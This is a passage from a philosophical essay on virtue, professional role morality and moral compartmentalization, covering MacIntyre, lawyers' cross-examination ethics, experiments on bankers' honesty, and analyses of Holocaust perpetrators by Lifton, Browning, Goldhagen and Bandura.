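MacIntyre can reply that people live their stories before they tell them, so the painter need not compose his autobiography as he goes. His neglect has causes and consequences whether or not he thinks about them. But Strawson anticipates something like this reply. He says that if making coffee counts as living a narrative because we have to do things in the right order, then the claim that we live narratives is trivial and can't tell us how to live.

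The painter does not need to see his life as a story to rank the goods in it. He only has to be able to weigh his Sundays in the studio against the years of his sons' childhood, and to accept that at fifty he must answer for promises he made at thirty, and an Episodic person can do both.

Strawson's warning also fits the painter, because a man who neglects his children may like to think that he sacrificed everything for art. MacIntyre would say that such stories can be true or false. For example, medieval writers told the life of Thomas Becket, the archbishop who quarrelled with Henry II, as the legend of a saint, but MacIntyre thinks it was really a tragedy. The painter's wife could correct her husband's story in the same way. But she would be relying on her honesty and judgment, and it is not clear what the story form adds to them.

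### Who decides between traditions

If people learn what a good life is from a tradition, then people from different traditions may disagree, and it is hard to see who could judge between them. MacIntyre says that Lutheran pietists taught their children to always tell everybody the truth, while traditional Bantu parents taught theirs not to tell the truth to strangers, who might use it for witchcraft. He thinks both codes recognise truthfulness as a virtue. That seems right, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

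His answer goes back to a 1977 essay about what he calls epistemological crises. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* explains, a person is in such a crisis when events undermine the way she has understood some part of her world, as when a friend unexpectedly betrays her. To get out of it, she needs both a new view and an understanding of how she could sensibly have held the old one and why it misled her so badly.

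MacIntyre later applied the idea to traditions. One tradition is better than another if it can solve problems that the other has failed to solve by the other's own standards, and can also explain that failure. Trenery (2014) develops this into a measure that people can apply only in retrospect and that justifies a tradition only provisionally. The measure answers the complaint that no tradition can be better than another, but it doesn't help people compare their traditions when both are doing well enough by their own standards.

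MacIntyre seems to have accepted limits of this sort. Mela reports that in *Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity* (2016) he admits that neither he nor his philosophical opponents have a knock-down argument. He adds that people may be able to settle a question in practice even when philosophers cannot settle it in theory.

### One wisdom or many

In *Phronesis (Practical Wisdom) as a Key to Moral Decision-Making*, Vaccarezza, Croce and Kristjánsson object that MacIntyre turns practical wisdom into a skill that people gain by experience within separate and possibly socially relative practices. If they are right, a painter would have one practical wisdom for portraits and another for his family, and nothing to help him choose when the two conflict.

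This complaint would be fair if MacIntyre's account stopped at practices, but it doesn't. In his chapter on Aristotle, he describes practical wisdom as the intellectual virtue without which nobody can exercise any virtue of character. Vaccarezza and colleagues describe a model in which wisdom includes a "blueprint", a person's general understanding of what matters in a flourishing life. The quest plays a similar role in MacIntyre's account, though he leaves the blueprint unfinished. A stronger complaint is that *After Virtue* says little about how anyone becomes good at the quest.

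MacIntyre says more about this in *Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity* (2016), where he begins with desire. A person learns to reason about her life by asking whether she has good reason to want what she wants, and she usually has to ask this with other people, in families, schools and workplaces. MacIntyre (2008) had argued in *What More Needs to Be Said?* that people can achieve their individual goods only by achieving, or at least aiming at, some goods in common, and that they have to work out in practice how the two are related. The 2016 book ends with the lives of four people, among them the Soviet novelist Vasily Grossman and the American judge Sandra Day O'Connor. These examples are useful, but they give no method for deciding how much weight to give to work and how much to family.

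### Whether MacIntyre answers the objection from scope

MacIntyre agrees that virtues are not skills, so he does not need to rebut the objection from scope. His account helps a skill theorist less than she might hope, because it mostly restates the objection. She can say that people learn honesty in practices much as they learn skills. But MacIntyre's definition of virtue also requires that honesty serve a whole life, which is the objection's second premise. The painter is excellent at portraits, but nothing he knows about them settles how much of his life they should take up.

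MacIntyre's account improves on the objection by connecting local excellence with virtue. Someone who accepts only the objection may think that the two have nothing to do with each other. MacIntyre can say that the painter's readiness to hear that a face is wrong is the same quality he would need to listen to his wife. He has practised it for years and now has to apply it to the way he lives. The nurse, too, would need more of a virtue she already has to tell her husband about the debt.

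MacIntyre mostly assumes that people carry a virtue over like this, but whether they do is a question about how they learn. The experiments on transfer give little reason to expect that a child who has stopped cheating at chess will also stop copying answers at school. MacIntyre could reply that a child who still copies answers has not yet acquired honesty. That protects his definition, but parents who hoped chess would teach their child honesty will still have to teach it some other way.

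## Professional virtues and good character outside work

MacIntyre assumed that a person who learns courage or honesty in a practice can draw on the same quality in the rest of her life. This is harder to believe of professions that praise traits few people would want in a friend. A role virtue is a disposition that makes someone good in a social or professional role, such as a doctor's steadiness or, perhaps, a lawyer's willingness to fight hard for a client she dislikes.

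Three questions about role virtues are easy to confuse:

- Can a trait be a virtue in a role and a vice outside it?
- Can a role permit what ordinary morality forbids?
- Do people who behave well at work also behave well elsewhere?

Philosophers have argued about traits and permissions mostly with lawyers in mind, while economists have collected evidence on whether people's conduct at work correlates with their conduct elsewhere.

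### A lawyer and a truthful witness

Suppose a defence lawyer represents a young man accused of robbing a shop at night. A woman waiting for a bus across the road has identified him, and the lawyer privately believes her. In court the lawyer asks how far away the bus stop was, whether the nearest street lamp was working, and how much wine she had drunk at dinner. The woman answers truthfully. By the end she sounds unsure of what she saw, as the lawyer intended, and she goes home feeling that a stranger has called her a liar in public.

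If the lawyer did this to her own sister to get their brother out of trouble, most people would call it cruel and dishonest. The nineteenth-century historian Thomas Macaulay asked whether a man in a barrister's wig should do for a guinea what he would think it wicked to do for an empire without the wig. More recently, the legal scholar Charles Fried asked whether a good lawyer can be a good person.

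Richard Wasserstrom, an American philosopher and lawyer, took up the problem in 1975, soon after the Watergate scandal, in which many of those implicated were lawyers. He wrote about role-differentiated behaviour, conduct in which a person's role changes or removes moral considerations that would otherwise count. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list other examples of his, including a parent who puts her own children's interests ahead of those of needier children and a scientist who tries to extend human knowledge without considering how people will use it.

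Wasserstrom thought lawyers were an extreme case. Lee's *Roles and Moral Irrelevance* quotes a passage in which he says that the role requires indifference to many ends and consequences that would undeniably matter in other contexts. One of his examples is a client who wants to disinherit her children because they opposed the Vietnam War. A friend might tell her this was a bad reason, but her lawyer is supposed to draft the will.

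### Traits that change their value

A defense lawyer has learned to find the weak point in whatever a person says and to press on it. Described that way, the trait is useful in court and obnoxious at dinner. A fuller description would include her reasons. She tests the evidence against people who may go to prison, because they can't do it well themselves. This disposition isn't a vice at dinner, because it has no occasion to appear there. MacIntyre similarly allowed that a ruthless explorer's knowledge of when to be ruthless might be a virtue, though ruthlessness is not.

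The answer depends partly on whether the lawyer can recognize when she has left the courtroom and change how she acts. Wasserstrom doubted that most professionals could. He thought lawyers learn to be competitive and aggressive rather than cooperative and compassionate, and that a profession shapes the whole person. Research on transfer only partly supports his worry. Skills often fail to help people with new tasks, but trained habits can persist where they do harm, as with the firefighters who would not drop their tools. The lawyer's training may not help her settle a quarrel with her sister, but it may still leave her unable to let a small inaccuracy pass.

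In *Politics and moral character*, the philosopher Bernard Williams says that politicians sometimes have to do morally disagreeable things, such as breaking a promise or making a deal with a crook. He wants politicians who are reluctant to do such things even when they must, because people who feel no reluctance are likely to do them when they don't have to.

If Williams is right about lawyers too, a good defence lawyer has to mind hurting the witness. She will ask about the street lamp, but not about the witness's treatment for depression ten years ago, which had no bearing on what the witness saw. A lawyer who doesn't mind may ask about both. On this view, a lawyer needs an ordinary virtue, kindness, to restrain the special traits of her role.

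But an accused man facing six years in prison might reasonably prefer the lawyer who doesn't mind, because he won't want his lawyer to hold back out of sympathy for someone else. Williams can reply that a person may do something thoroughly and still dislike doing it, as a good surgeon does when she has to amputate. That is true, but people who can do both may be uncommon. Michel de Montaigne, the sixteenth-century essayist, preferred to leave society's vicious but necessary offices to tougher citizens, and Arthur Applbaum (2000) begins from this passage in *Ethics for Adversaries*. Williams's argument counts against Montaigne's arrangement, which would give the dirtiest work to the people least likely to notice when it had become unnecessary.

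In *Virtue Ethics and Professional Roles*, Justin Oakley and Dean Cocking start from the common belief that traits which are vices in ordinary life can be virtues in a profession. They argue that a trait is a virtue in a role only if it helps the person achieve the profession's proper goal, and that this goal must itself be an important human good that people need in order to flourish. Medicine meets this condition because people need health. A doctor's emotional distance is then a virtue if it helps her treat frightened patients, but not if it merely makes her day easier.

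They also hold that a good professional has a "regulative ideal", an idea of excellence she has absorbed so fully that it guides her conduct and motives even when she isn't thinking about it. *A practical philosophy for doctors?*, a review in an Australian medical journal, lists compassion, truthfulness and courage among the virtues they expect of a doctor. These are ordinary virtues, so in medicine the test leaves little room for a trait that is good at work and bad at home.

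The test is harder to apply to law. In remarks that *Lawyer Distinguished From Other Professionals* reproduces, Wasserstrom wrote that it is good in itself to try to cure disease, but not to try to win every lawsuit. Oakley and Cocking can reply that the proper goal of law is justice rather than winning. But when the defence lawyer discredits the witness, she works against justice if it means that guilty people are convicted, and serves it if it means that the state must prove its case before it locks anyone up. Their test can't settle which of these justice requires, so we can't use it to decide whether her combativeness is a virtue.

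A trait also isn't a virtue just because it serves an important good. A detective who is willing to frighten a suspect's wife with lies, for example, may help keep the public safe. Oakley and Cocking therefore need some limit on what a professional may do for a good end.

### What a role can permit

A role can clearly create duties, as when Dougherty's working doctor has a duty to see patients. It is harder to see how a role could cancel a duty that a person owes to everyone.

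Wasserstrom's example of the parent doesn't help much with this. Ordinary morality already allows a mother to pay for her son's dentist while a neighbour's child has worse teeth. But the witness is telling the truth, and she has an ordinary moral claim on the lawyer who is trying to make a jury distrust her.

The usual defence appeals to the legal system as a whole. If lawyers defended only the people they believed, they would in effect be deciding cases before trial, and an innocent man who seemed dishonest would go to court without a lawyer. *Moral Judgment and Professional Legitimation* gives a broader argument. People disagree about what is just, and law exists to settle their disagreements by a procedure they can share. Lawyers who acted on their own moral judgment of each case would undermine that procedure.

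Applbaum begins his answer to defences of this kind with Charles-Henri Sanson, whom Louis XVI appointed executioner of Paris. Sanson served the old regime for years, and after the Revolution he executed the king and then the members of one defeated faction after another. At every stage he could have said that he was only doing what his office required, as many officials who took part in later atrocities did. Anyone who thinks a role excuses the lawyer has to explain why it wouldn't excuse Sanson.

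Applbaum examines the arguments that lawyers, managers and officials give for harming people in the course of their work. Some appeal to consent, as boxers might. But the woman at the bus stop, who came to court because she saw a robbery, never agreed to a contest. Others redescribe the act, saying that the lawyer is practising advocacy, not deceiving anyone. But the lawyer may also be trying to make the jury believe something false, and calling this advocacy doesn't stop it from being deception. Applbaum concludes that such arguments are weaker than professionals suppose, and that institutions ordinarily can't make otherwise wrong acts permissible.

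This is convincing against the idea that a role grants permission by itself. But the lawyer may have a better reason than her role. The young man faces police officers, prosecutors and perhaps a forensic laboratory, and she is the only person on his side. Wasserstrom thought a criminal defence lawyer's conduct was justifiable, largely because of the special needs of someone accused of a crime, but he was much less sure about lawyers in general. A chemical company's lawyer who discredited a truthful witness to save the company money could use the same techniques and cite the same professional code, but she would have a much weaker excuse.

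The client's needs justify what the defence lawyer does, but they also limit it. The lamp really was out, and the jury ought to know that. She can argue that the prosecution has not proved its case, because that is the question the jury has to answer. Her client's needs don't justify suggesting that the woman made up her story for attention, or humiliating her over an old illness. Even if the lawyer keeps to these limits, there is some deception, since she hopes the jury will doubt a memory that she thinks is accurate. That still matters morally, though it is easier to excuse than an outright lie.

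For Williams, an act can be justified and still leave somebody with a fair complaint. If a truthful witness suffers under cross-examination, a decent lawyer would regret this even if she would do it again. A defender of legal procedure might answer that such regret is dangerous. A lawyer who feels guilty about cross-examining honest people may go easier on them when she dislikes her client, and unpopular defendants would get worse trials. She can guard against this risk by deciding beforehand which lines of questioning the case requires, whoever the client is.

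### Bankers and coin tosses

Arguments about lawyers don't settle whether people behave the same way at work as elsewhere. A job might change how honest a person is while she is doing it. People who are more dishonest than others in private might also be more dishonest than others at work. Researchers have studied these possibilities separately, and evidence for one isn't evidence against the other.

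In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal tested whether reminding bankers of their job made them less honest. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in the industry for 11.5 years on average. They randomly assigned 61 to answer seven questions about their work, such as their function at the bank, and the other 67 to answer questions about things like how much television they watched.

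Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, and participants knew in advance which side would win. They collected their winnings only if they had won at least as much as a person drawn at random from a pilot study, a rule the researchers added to imitate competition in banking.

Nobody could tell whether any one person had lied, but an honest group should win about half its tosses. The bankers who answered questions about television reported winning 51.6 percent of theirs, which could easily be luck. Those who answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2 percent. If the bankers in this second group lied only in their own favour, they reported about 16 percent of their losing tosses as wins.

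Cohn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 133 people who worked in other industries, and reminding them of their jobs had no significant effect. Questions about banks had no significant effect on 222 students either, so thinking about money probably doesn't explain the bankers' results on its own. Bankers who were reminded of their jobs agreed more strongly that social status depends mainly on financial success, and people who agreed with this also tended to report more wins. The researchers concluded that the culture of banking weakened people's honesty.

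That conclusion is less secure because the employees from other industries, with both groups combined, reported wins on about 58 percent of their tosses, almost exactly the figure for the bankers reminded of their work. So the bankers who thought about work were no more dishonest than other employees, while those who thought about television were unusually honest.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo ran the same test with 768 employees of two other banks (*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, 2019).

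| Bankers | Number | Wins reported without a reminder | Wins reported after a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| International bank (Cohn and colleagues) | 128 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Asia-Pacific bank (Rahwan and colleagues) | 620 | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Middle Eastern bank (Rahwan and colleagues) | 148 | 54.9% | 56.9% |

Neither new difference was statistically significant. The new studies also differed from the original. The top prize was about $140 instead of $200, and the researchers told participants that the study was about norms and attitudes among professionals. Both new banks were commercial banks, whereas Rahwan and colleagues describe the original one as an investment bank. About 30 percent of the Asia-Pacific bankers said they had heard of research like this.

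In the Middle East the reminder may not have worked at all. To check whether participants were thinking about banking, the researchers asked them to complete words such as "_ _ock". Of the 71 people reminded of their jobs, 47 wrote "clock" and two wrote "stock".

The sample is another problem. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, the replication team approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only the two commercial banks agreed to take part. The original team replied that banks with a record of misconduct were probably the least willing to let researchers in. This could explain the smaller effect, but the same argument could be used to dismiss any failed replication that needed a bank's approval.

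The results also conflict less than they seem to. The original study had only 128 participants, so its results are consistent with a true effect anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 percentage points. The new studies together are consistent with anything from a drop of about one point to a rise of nearly four. An effect of one to three points would fit both, and it would matter much less than the first headlines suggested.

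Later experiments suggest that a role's effect on honesty depends on the role and on where people perform it. Huber and Huber (2020), in *Bad bankers no more?*, gave 415 financial professionals a choice between reporting a true number and a more profitable false one. Their honesty depended on whether the instructions described the choice in abstract, neutral or financial terms. Drupp, Khadjavi and Voss (2024) had scientists in several regions report coin tosses after reminding them of either their work or their private lives. The reminder's effect in North America was the opposite of its effect in Southern Europe and East Asia. Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat* reports that, before the banking study, Maréchal and others had found that prison inmates cheated more when reminded of their criminal past.

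A reminder before a ten-minute survey provides little evidence about Wasserstrom's fear that a profession shapes the whole person over decades. Rahwan and colleagues did find that among 38 people in their Asia-Pacific sample who used to work in banking, a reminder of their present profession increased the wins they reported. This might mean that the habits of a job outlast it, but the researchers say the group is too small for a firm conclusion.

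### Infidelity and misconduct

In 2015 hackers published the customer records of Ashley Madison, a website for married people looking for affairs. The records covered 36 million accounts, including those of about a million paying users in the United States, according to UT Austin's *Marital Infidelity and Professional Misconduct Linked, Study Shows*. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, used the records to compare private and professional conduct among police officers, financial advisers, people whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of white-collar crime, and senior executives.

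Police officers and financial advisers who used the site were significantly more likely to have committed professional misconduct. In an earlier version of the paper, Griffin and colleagues reported that advisers with a record of misconduct and the white-collar defendants were about twice as likely as others to use the site. Companies whose chief executive or chief financial officer used the site were more than twice as likely to engage in corporate misconduct. Differences between regions, firms and executives did not explain the link.

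The researchers said in an interview, *Marriage Cheaters More Likely to Misbehave at Work*, that their findings count against the view that ethics is situational and support the classical view of virtue. The first claim is fair against anyone who thinks that private conduct does not help predict conduct at work. But Doris denies only that such links are strong enough to show that most people have global traits.

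A doubled risk can leave most cases unexplained, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 advisers have a record of misconduct, and that 4 percent of those 100 use the site, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Then 4 advisers with a record use it, and so do 18 without one. A user is nearly twice as likely as the average adviser to have a record, yet 18 of the 22 users have none, and 96 of the 100 advisers with a record don't use the site.

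The trait behind both kinds of conduct is also uncertain. It could be dishonesty, but a man who enjoys risk, or who thinks rules don't apply to him, might also cheat on his wife and on his clients. The study counts only people whose affairs or misconduct left a record, so the link may partly reflect carelessness about getting caught. Using a site for affairs is also a much more deliberate betrayal than avoiding a subject at supper. The nurse's good record on her ward is therefore some evidence that she is honest at home, but weak evidence even if the link is as strong for nurses as it is for advisers.

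The banking experiments and the infidelity study are compatible. Suppose one adviser lies to clients more often than another. If both moved to a firm that paid bonuses for misleading people, both would probably lie more, and the first might still lie more than the second. The evidence that both would lie more is modest, and none of these studies followed the same people from one job to another to see whether those who lied more than others continued to do so.

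It matters to an employer whether the job mostly makes people worse or mostly attracts worse people. Cohn and colleagues suggest that bankers should take a professional oath, as doctors do, and that banks should stop paying people for dishonest results. Those measures could help if the job makes people worse, though the experiment didn't test an oath. If the problem is mostly who applies, a bank would do better to look at how applicants have behaved before. It would learn more from how they treated previous clients than from their marriages, which are private.

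## Moral compartmentalization: decent private lives and participation in atrocity

People who betray their spouses are somewhat more likely to cheat at work, but a man can still be gentle at home and do terrible things in his job. Scholars have found such men among those who carried out the murder of Europe's Jews. Anyone who thinks that virtues can be confined to one part of life, or that they are skills, has to decide whether such a man was really kind to his children.

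### Different standards in different places

Compartmentalization means living by different moral standards in different parts of one's life without comparing them. In *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, MacIntyre (1999) describes a mild case from the 1970s, when he took part in a study of American electric power companies. Executives gave somewhat different answers to much the same questions depending on whether they spoke as executives, parents or citizens, and they seemed unaware of it. They had no trouble with the idea that people might use less electricity when they spoke as citizens, but could not seriously consider it when they spoke as executives.

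Suppose a man teaches his children never to take advantage of weaker people, and works selling expensive loans to pensioners who don't understand them. He is a hypocrite if he doesn't believe what he tells his children and only wants them to think well of him. He is weak-willed if he knows that selling the loans is wrong and does it anyway for the bonus. He has compartmentalized his life if he believes that nobody should take advantage of the weak, also believes that there is nothing wrong with making a sale, and has never considered the two beliefs together.

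Some differences between home and work are harmless. The salesman doesn't hug his customers or pay their dentists' bills, and he could explain this to his children without embarrassment. He is applying the same values to different relationships. He would find it much harder to explain the loans to them, and he might change the subject.

MacIntyre thinks modern life encourages compartmentalization because people have different acquaintances at work, at home and at the sports club, so hardly anyone knows them in every setting. Colleagues also enforce the separation. If a power company executive had proposed at a policy meeting that customers use less power, the others might have treated it as a joke, and they would have stopped listening if he had persisted. MacIntyre also describes a scientist who keeps quiet when his company exaggerates his results to support its share price, but who would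 expect other scientists to expose anyone who falsified data in a professional journal. At a party, he lies to escape bores. He often moves between these standards without noticing.

### Doubling at Auschwitz

At Auschwitz, SS doctors decided which arriving prisoners would work and which would go straight to the gas chambers. In *The Nazi Doctors*, the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1986) tried to explain how physicians could do this. His explanation was doubling, "the division of the self into two functioning wholes". A doctor formed an Auschwitz self, which did the work of the camp, and kept his earlier self, which let him still think of himself as a humane physician, husband and father.

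According to Lifton, the second self formed during a new doctor's first weeks at Auschwitz, when he was afraid of dying and of falling apart. One doctor, whom Lifton calls Ernst B., said that a person could react like a normal human being only for the first few hours there. A doctor who stayed needed some way to function, and his colleagues and superiors expected him to find it. Lifton compares a doctor's first selections to a baptism because they confirmed the new self. From then on, Lifton says, the Auschwitz self governed the doctor's daily life, and the earlier self appeared only at odd moments and with family and friends outside the camp.

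The doctor knew that he selected people, but he did not interpret selections as murder. The Auschwitz self did this work and the earlier self disowned it, so he avoided feeling guilty. Lifton distinguishes this from multiple personality, which usually begins in childhood and in which the selves often don't know about each other. He thinks a mild form of doubling is common in medicine. A student who has to dissect a corpse, often on the first day of medical school, develops what Lifton calls a "medical self" that can bear it. This makes it hard to say where ordinary adjustment to a role ends and doubling begins.

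Eduard Wirths, the chief doctor at Auschwitz, is Lifton's most detailed example of a good family man. *Healing-Killing Conflict*, the chapter about him, describes a conscientious country doctor whom people found compassionate and soft. He was also an ardent Nazi who joined the party in 1933 and volunteered to work for a state office for racial matters. In his letters from the camp, he asked tenderly about his wife's health, delighted in a baby's first tooth, and listed his purchases for the house, including a children's table with four matching chairs and a hobbyhorse.

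But Wirths's letters don't show two separate selves. The day after he arrived at the camp, he wrote to his wife that everything he did was for her and the children, and that the work in this wild country "must be done for our children", as Lifton quotes him. He treated his work there as a sacrifice for his family. Lifton's theory allows for this, because he says the two selves were connected as well as independent, but then almost any relation between a doctor's work and his home life would fit the theory.

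The claim that all the Auschwitz doctors doubled has a similar problem. Lifton finds doubling in conflict, ease and avoidance alike, so it is hard to think of anything a doctor could have done that would count against the claim. In the part of the book called *The Psychology of Genocide*, he says that Wirths doubled with great inner conflict and that Ernst B., who avoided selections, doubled to a limited degree. Josef Mengele took to the camp so readily that Lifton wonders whether he needed to double at all, but he decides that Mengele must have, because Mengele befriended children and then drove some of them to the gas chamber himself.

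The evidence about the doctors' minds is also thin. In the book's introduction, *This World Is Not This World*, Lifton says he interviewed 28 doctors and a pharmacist who had held important positions in Nazi medicine. Only five of the doctors had worked in concentration camps, three of them in Auschwitz. He also interviewed 12 other Nazi professionals and 80 former prisoners who had worked on the Auschwitz medical blocks. The prisoners were well placed to report what the SS doctors did, but they could only guess at how those doctors saw themselves. The doctors, interviewed decades later, had good reason to say that the self that killed was not their real self.

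Some people objected to the project itself. The Los Angeles Times' 1986 review of *The Nazi Doctors* mentions a warning to Lifton that psychology might replace condemnation with "insights". Lifton insists that a doctor was responsible for his doubling even though he was unaware of much of it. Although nobody chooses what he is unaware of, a doctor did know that he was staying in the camp, and Lifton thinks the doctors there tended to be committed Nazis who had probably, to some degree, selected themselves.

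### The policemen at Józefów

The historian Christopher Browning studied killers who were less likely to have selected themselves, the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 from Hamburg. They were mostly civilians whom the army considered too old for the front. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) draws on the postwar interrogations of 210 of them, whose average age was 39. Over 60 percent were working class, many of them dock workers and truck drivers, and about 35 percent were lower-middle class. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party in 1942.

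On July 13, 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp assembled the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 at dawn outside the Polish village of Józefów. With tears in his eyes, he told them to round up the Jews, send the young men to a labour camp, and shoot the women, children and elderly. Then he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward, and his captain berated him until Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Ten or twelve others followed. The night before, a reserve lieutenant who owned a lumber business had said that he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children, and Trapp had let him escort the labourers instead.

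The rest went into the village and then the forest. Each policeman walked a victim to the shooting site, made him or her lie face down, and fired at close range. Some asked a sergeant for other work when they learned what the task was. Others shot one or two people and could not go on, or stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy. By evening they had killed about 1,500 people. That night they ate almost nothing and drank heavily. LitCharts' *Ordinary Men*, a study guide to Browning's later book, gives his estimate that between 10 and 20 percent opted out at some point.

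The battalion had about 500 members. Over the next 16 months, according to Publishers Weekly's *Ordinary Men*, it shot some 38,000 Jews and sent 45,000 others to the gas chambers at Treblinka.

In *Ordinary Men*, Browning doubts that fear of punishment explains this, since Trapp had offered the men a way out. He gives more weight to careerism and pressure from comrades. When prosecutors questioned the men years later, most denied having had a choice or said they had not heard that part of Trapp's speech. One who admitted having had a choice said he hadn't wanted his comrades to think him a coward, and another said, "I was cowardly."

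The men who stopped killing are a less encouraging example than they seem, because several pleaded weakness or shaky nerves instead of saying that the killing was wrong. Pleading weakness may have been safest, but it let their comrades go on thinking that a stronger man would have continued.

### Goldhagen's explanation

Daniel Goldhagen, who used the records of the same kind of investigation, thought that the killers believed in what they were doing. He debated the question with Browning at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum in April 1996, and the museum published their speeches in *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996). His argument has three steps:

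1. Well before Hitler, most Germans had come to accept an antisemitism that called for eliminating Jews and their power from Germany.
2. The killers shared this view, so they thought the extermination just and necessary.
3. The killers were representative of German society, so the vast majority of ordinary Germans were prepared to kill Jews.

As evidence for the first step, Goldhagen reports that 19 of the 28 prominent antisemitic writers who proposed solutions to the so-called Jewish problem between 1861 and 1895 called for physical extermination. This shows the idea was available long before 1933. But a sample of prominent antisemites can't show what a Hamburg dock worker thought, so the first step needs other support, such as Goldhagen's evidence about churches, newspapers and professions.

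Browning thinks antisemitism mattered but was not enough to explain the killings. The men of the battalion had grown up before the Nazis came to power, in one of the least Nazified cities in Germany, and most came from a social class whose politics had been anti-Nazi. In answering Goldhagen he also pointed to a few Luxembourgers in the battalion, who had grown up in a different political culture and do not seem to have behaved very differently. That evidence is slight, because it rests largely on what their German comrades did not mention. Ukrainians, Lithuanians and Latvians also did much of the most brutal work when the Germans emptied the ghettos, though the Germans had recruited them from prisoner-of-war camps, and some may have joined to get out. Hatred of Jews does not explain every killing by the battalion. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Perpetrators* records that a Polish court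 convicted four men from the battalion for their part in killing 78 Poles.

Trapp's speech is also some evidence against Goldhagen. If the men had already thought the killing just, their commander would hardly have needed to remind them that bombs were falling on German women and children. But people can be sickened by something they believe is necessary, so the men's distress afterwards does not settle whether they thought the killing just. Belief and conformity may also have worked together. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Order Police Battalion 101* notes that the training of police reservists included Nazi ideology, and a man who half believes that his victims are enemies will find it easier to go along with his comrades.

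Later historians have extended the question to non-Germans. Frydel's *Ordinary Men* applies it to the Polish "Blue Police", who served under the German Order Police, and says that nobody had yet included them in the wider debates about perpetrators.

Neither explanation needs compartmentalization, because under either one a policeman might have had the same conscience at home and at work. If Goldhagen is right, the killers had a single set of standards that left Jews out, so a policeman could love his own children and shoot Jewish children without feeling any inconsistency. If Browning is right, some of the killers resemble Milgram's obedient participants, who continued despite their distress, and the man who called himself cowardly describes something like weakness of will, a failure to follow his conscience.

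### How a conscience stays quiet

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, tried to explain how people with ordinary moral standards can act against them without reproaching themselves. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, says that moral standards do not control conduct unless something activates them, and that people can selectively switch off their self-reproach. He calls this moral disengagement. In *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002) he sorts the methods by what they affect:

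- the act, which people justify by a good cause, compare with something worse, or describe in harmless words;
- their own part in it, which they shift to a superior or share out among many people;
- the harm, which they ignore, play down or distort;
- the victims, whom they blame or regard as less than human.

Several of these methods appear in Trapp's speech. He called the massacre a very unpleasant task, compared it with the bombing of Germany, and said the orders came from above. Two witnesses remembered him saying that the Jews of the village had supported the partisans. Ignoring the harm was much harder for the men, because they shot people at arm's length and came back with blood on their uniforms. Trapp was better able to ignore it, since nobody remembered seeing him at the shooting site.

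Moral disengagement is a simpler idea than doubling because a policeman needs only a reason why his usual standards don't apply, not a second self. But he may have thought of the reason after he shot, or even twenty years later when a prosecutor questioned him. Trapp's speech is better evidence than the interrogations because the men heard it before they killed anyone. Still, the men who stepped forward to be excused heard the same speech, so hearing its excuses doesn't prove that the others were moved by them.

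### The man who scheduled the trains

MacIntyre's 1999 lecture begins with an imaginary railway official called J, who was also a father and the treasurer of his sports club. His teachers taught him that a good person does his duty and does not meddle in other people's. Early in his career J was mildly curious about what his trains carried, but his superiors told him firmly that it was not his concern, and he got into the habit of not asking. Later the trains carried munitions, and took Jews to extermination camps. When people questioned him afterwards, he said sincerely that he had not known, and that it was not for someone in his position to know.

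Sometimes a role excuses people from considering certain facts. MacIntyre's example is an examiner who should give the prize to the candidate with the highest marks, even if winning will make an arrogant candidate a worse person. But a clerk in a lost property office should not return a handgun to an owner he knows to be dangerously paranoid, although returning things is his job. MacIntyre thinks being a moral agent includes being able to tell such cases apart and give reasons. J never asked whether his responsibilities as a railwayman were his only ones.

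J could answer that nobody had taught him to question his role. MacIntyre takes this seriously because he thinks people learn to do so only with family, friends or fellow workers who will criticise their reasons. They also need to see themselves as more than their roles, and to hold themselves accountable for more than performing them well. Someone with integrity refuses to be different kinds of person in different settings, and someone with constancy pursues the same goods over long periods. When a society makes conversations that test people's reasons rare, fewer people develop these virtues.

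MacIntyre argues that divided people help to create their own division. A ticket-seller has to decide whether to be cheerful or sullen, careful or careless, and once he asks how best to do his job, he may ask whether he should go on doing it that way. Keeping himself from questioning the role takes practice and a peculiar kind of self-discipline, which others can encourage but can't exercise for him. MacIntyre therefore thinks such people's ignorance results partly from their own refusal to think further. He holds J even more responsible, since J was proud of the way he lived.

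The argument is convincing about J because he was once curious. He is like a man who puts his bills in a drawer unopened and is to blame for not knowing what he owes. The argument is less convincing about someone who grew up without hearing anyone question a role. MacIntyre says that such people are unaware of the problem, and it is hard to refuse something one has never thought of. They may still share some responsibility, but surely less than J.

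Only people at a distance from the killing could be ignorant of it. In June 1942, sixteen Viennese policemen guarded about 1,000 Jews on a three-day journey to the killing centre at Sobibor, where the Germans murdered almost all of them on arrival. The Holocaust Memorial Museum counts more than 700 transports under such guards and thinks that the policemen almost certainly knew where the trains were going, so J's defence would not have helped them. The Montreal Review's *Ordinary Men*, an extract from Browning's book, also distinguishes the specialist at his desk from the men who shot at close range.

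### Whether the kind father was kind

Lifton reports that Wirths's daughter remembered her father fondly, and that her mother had told her he was "a good man and a really good father". These witnesses loved him, and the letters are his own, so the evidence is not impartial. But even if it is accurate, and he was patient with his children and did much for them, he also spent two and a half years at Auschwitz and performed selections there.

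One answer is that Wirths had a local virtue. Badhwar allows a virtue to be limited to one broad area of life, and family life is such an area. Wirths seems to have cared about his children for their own sake, even under strain and when only his family could see it. We also call people kind parents without asking what they do at work. Anyone who denies that he was kind at home has to explain what his daughter remembered.

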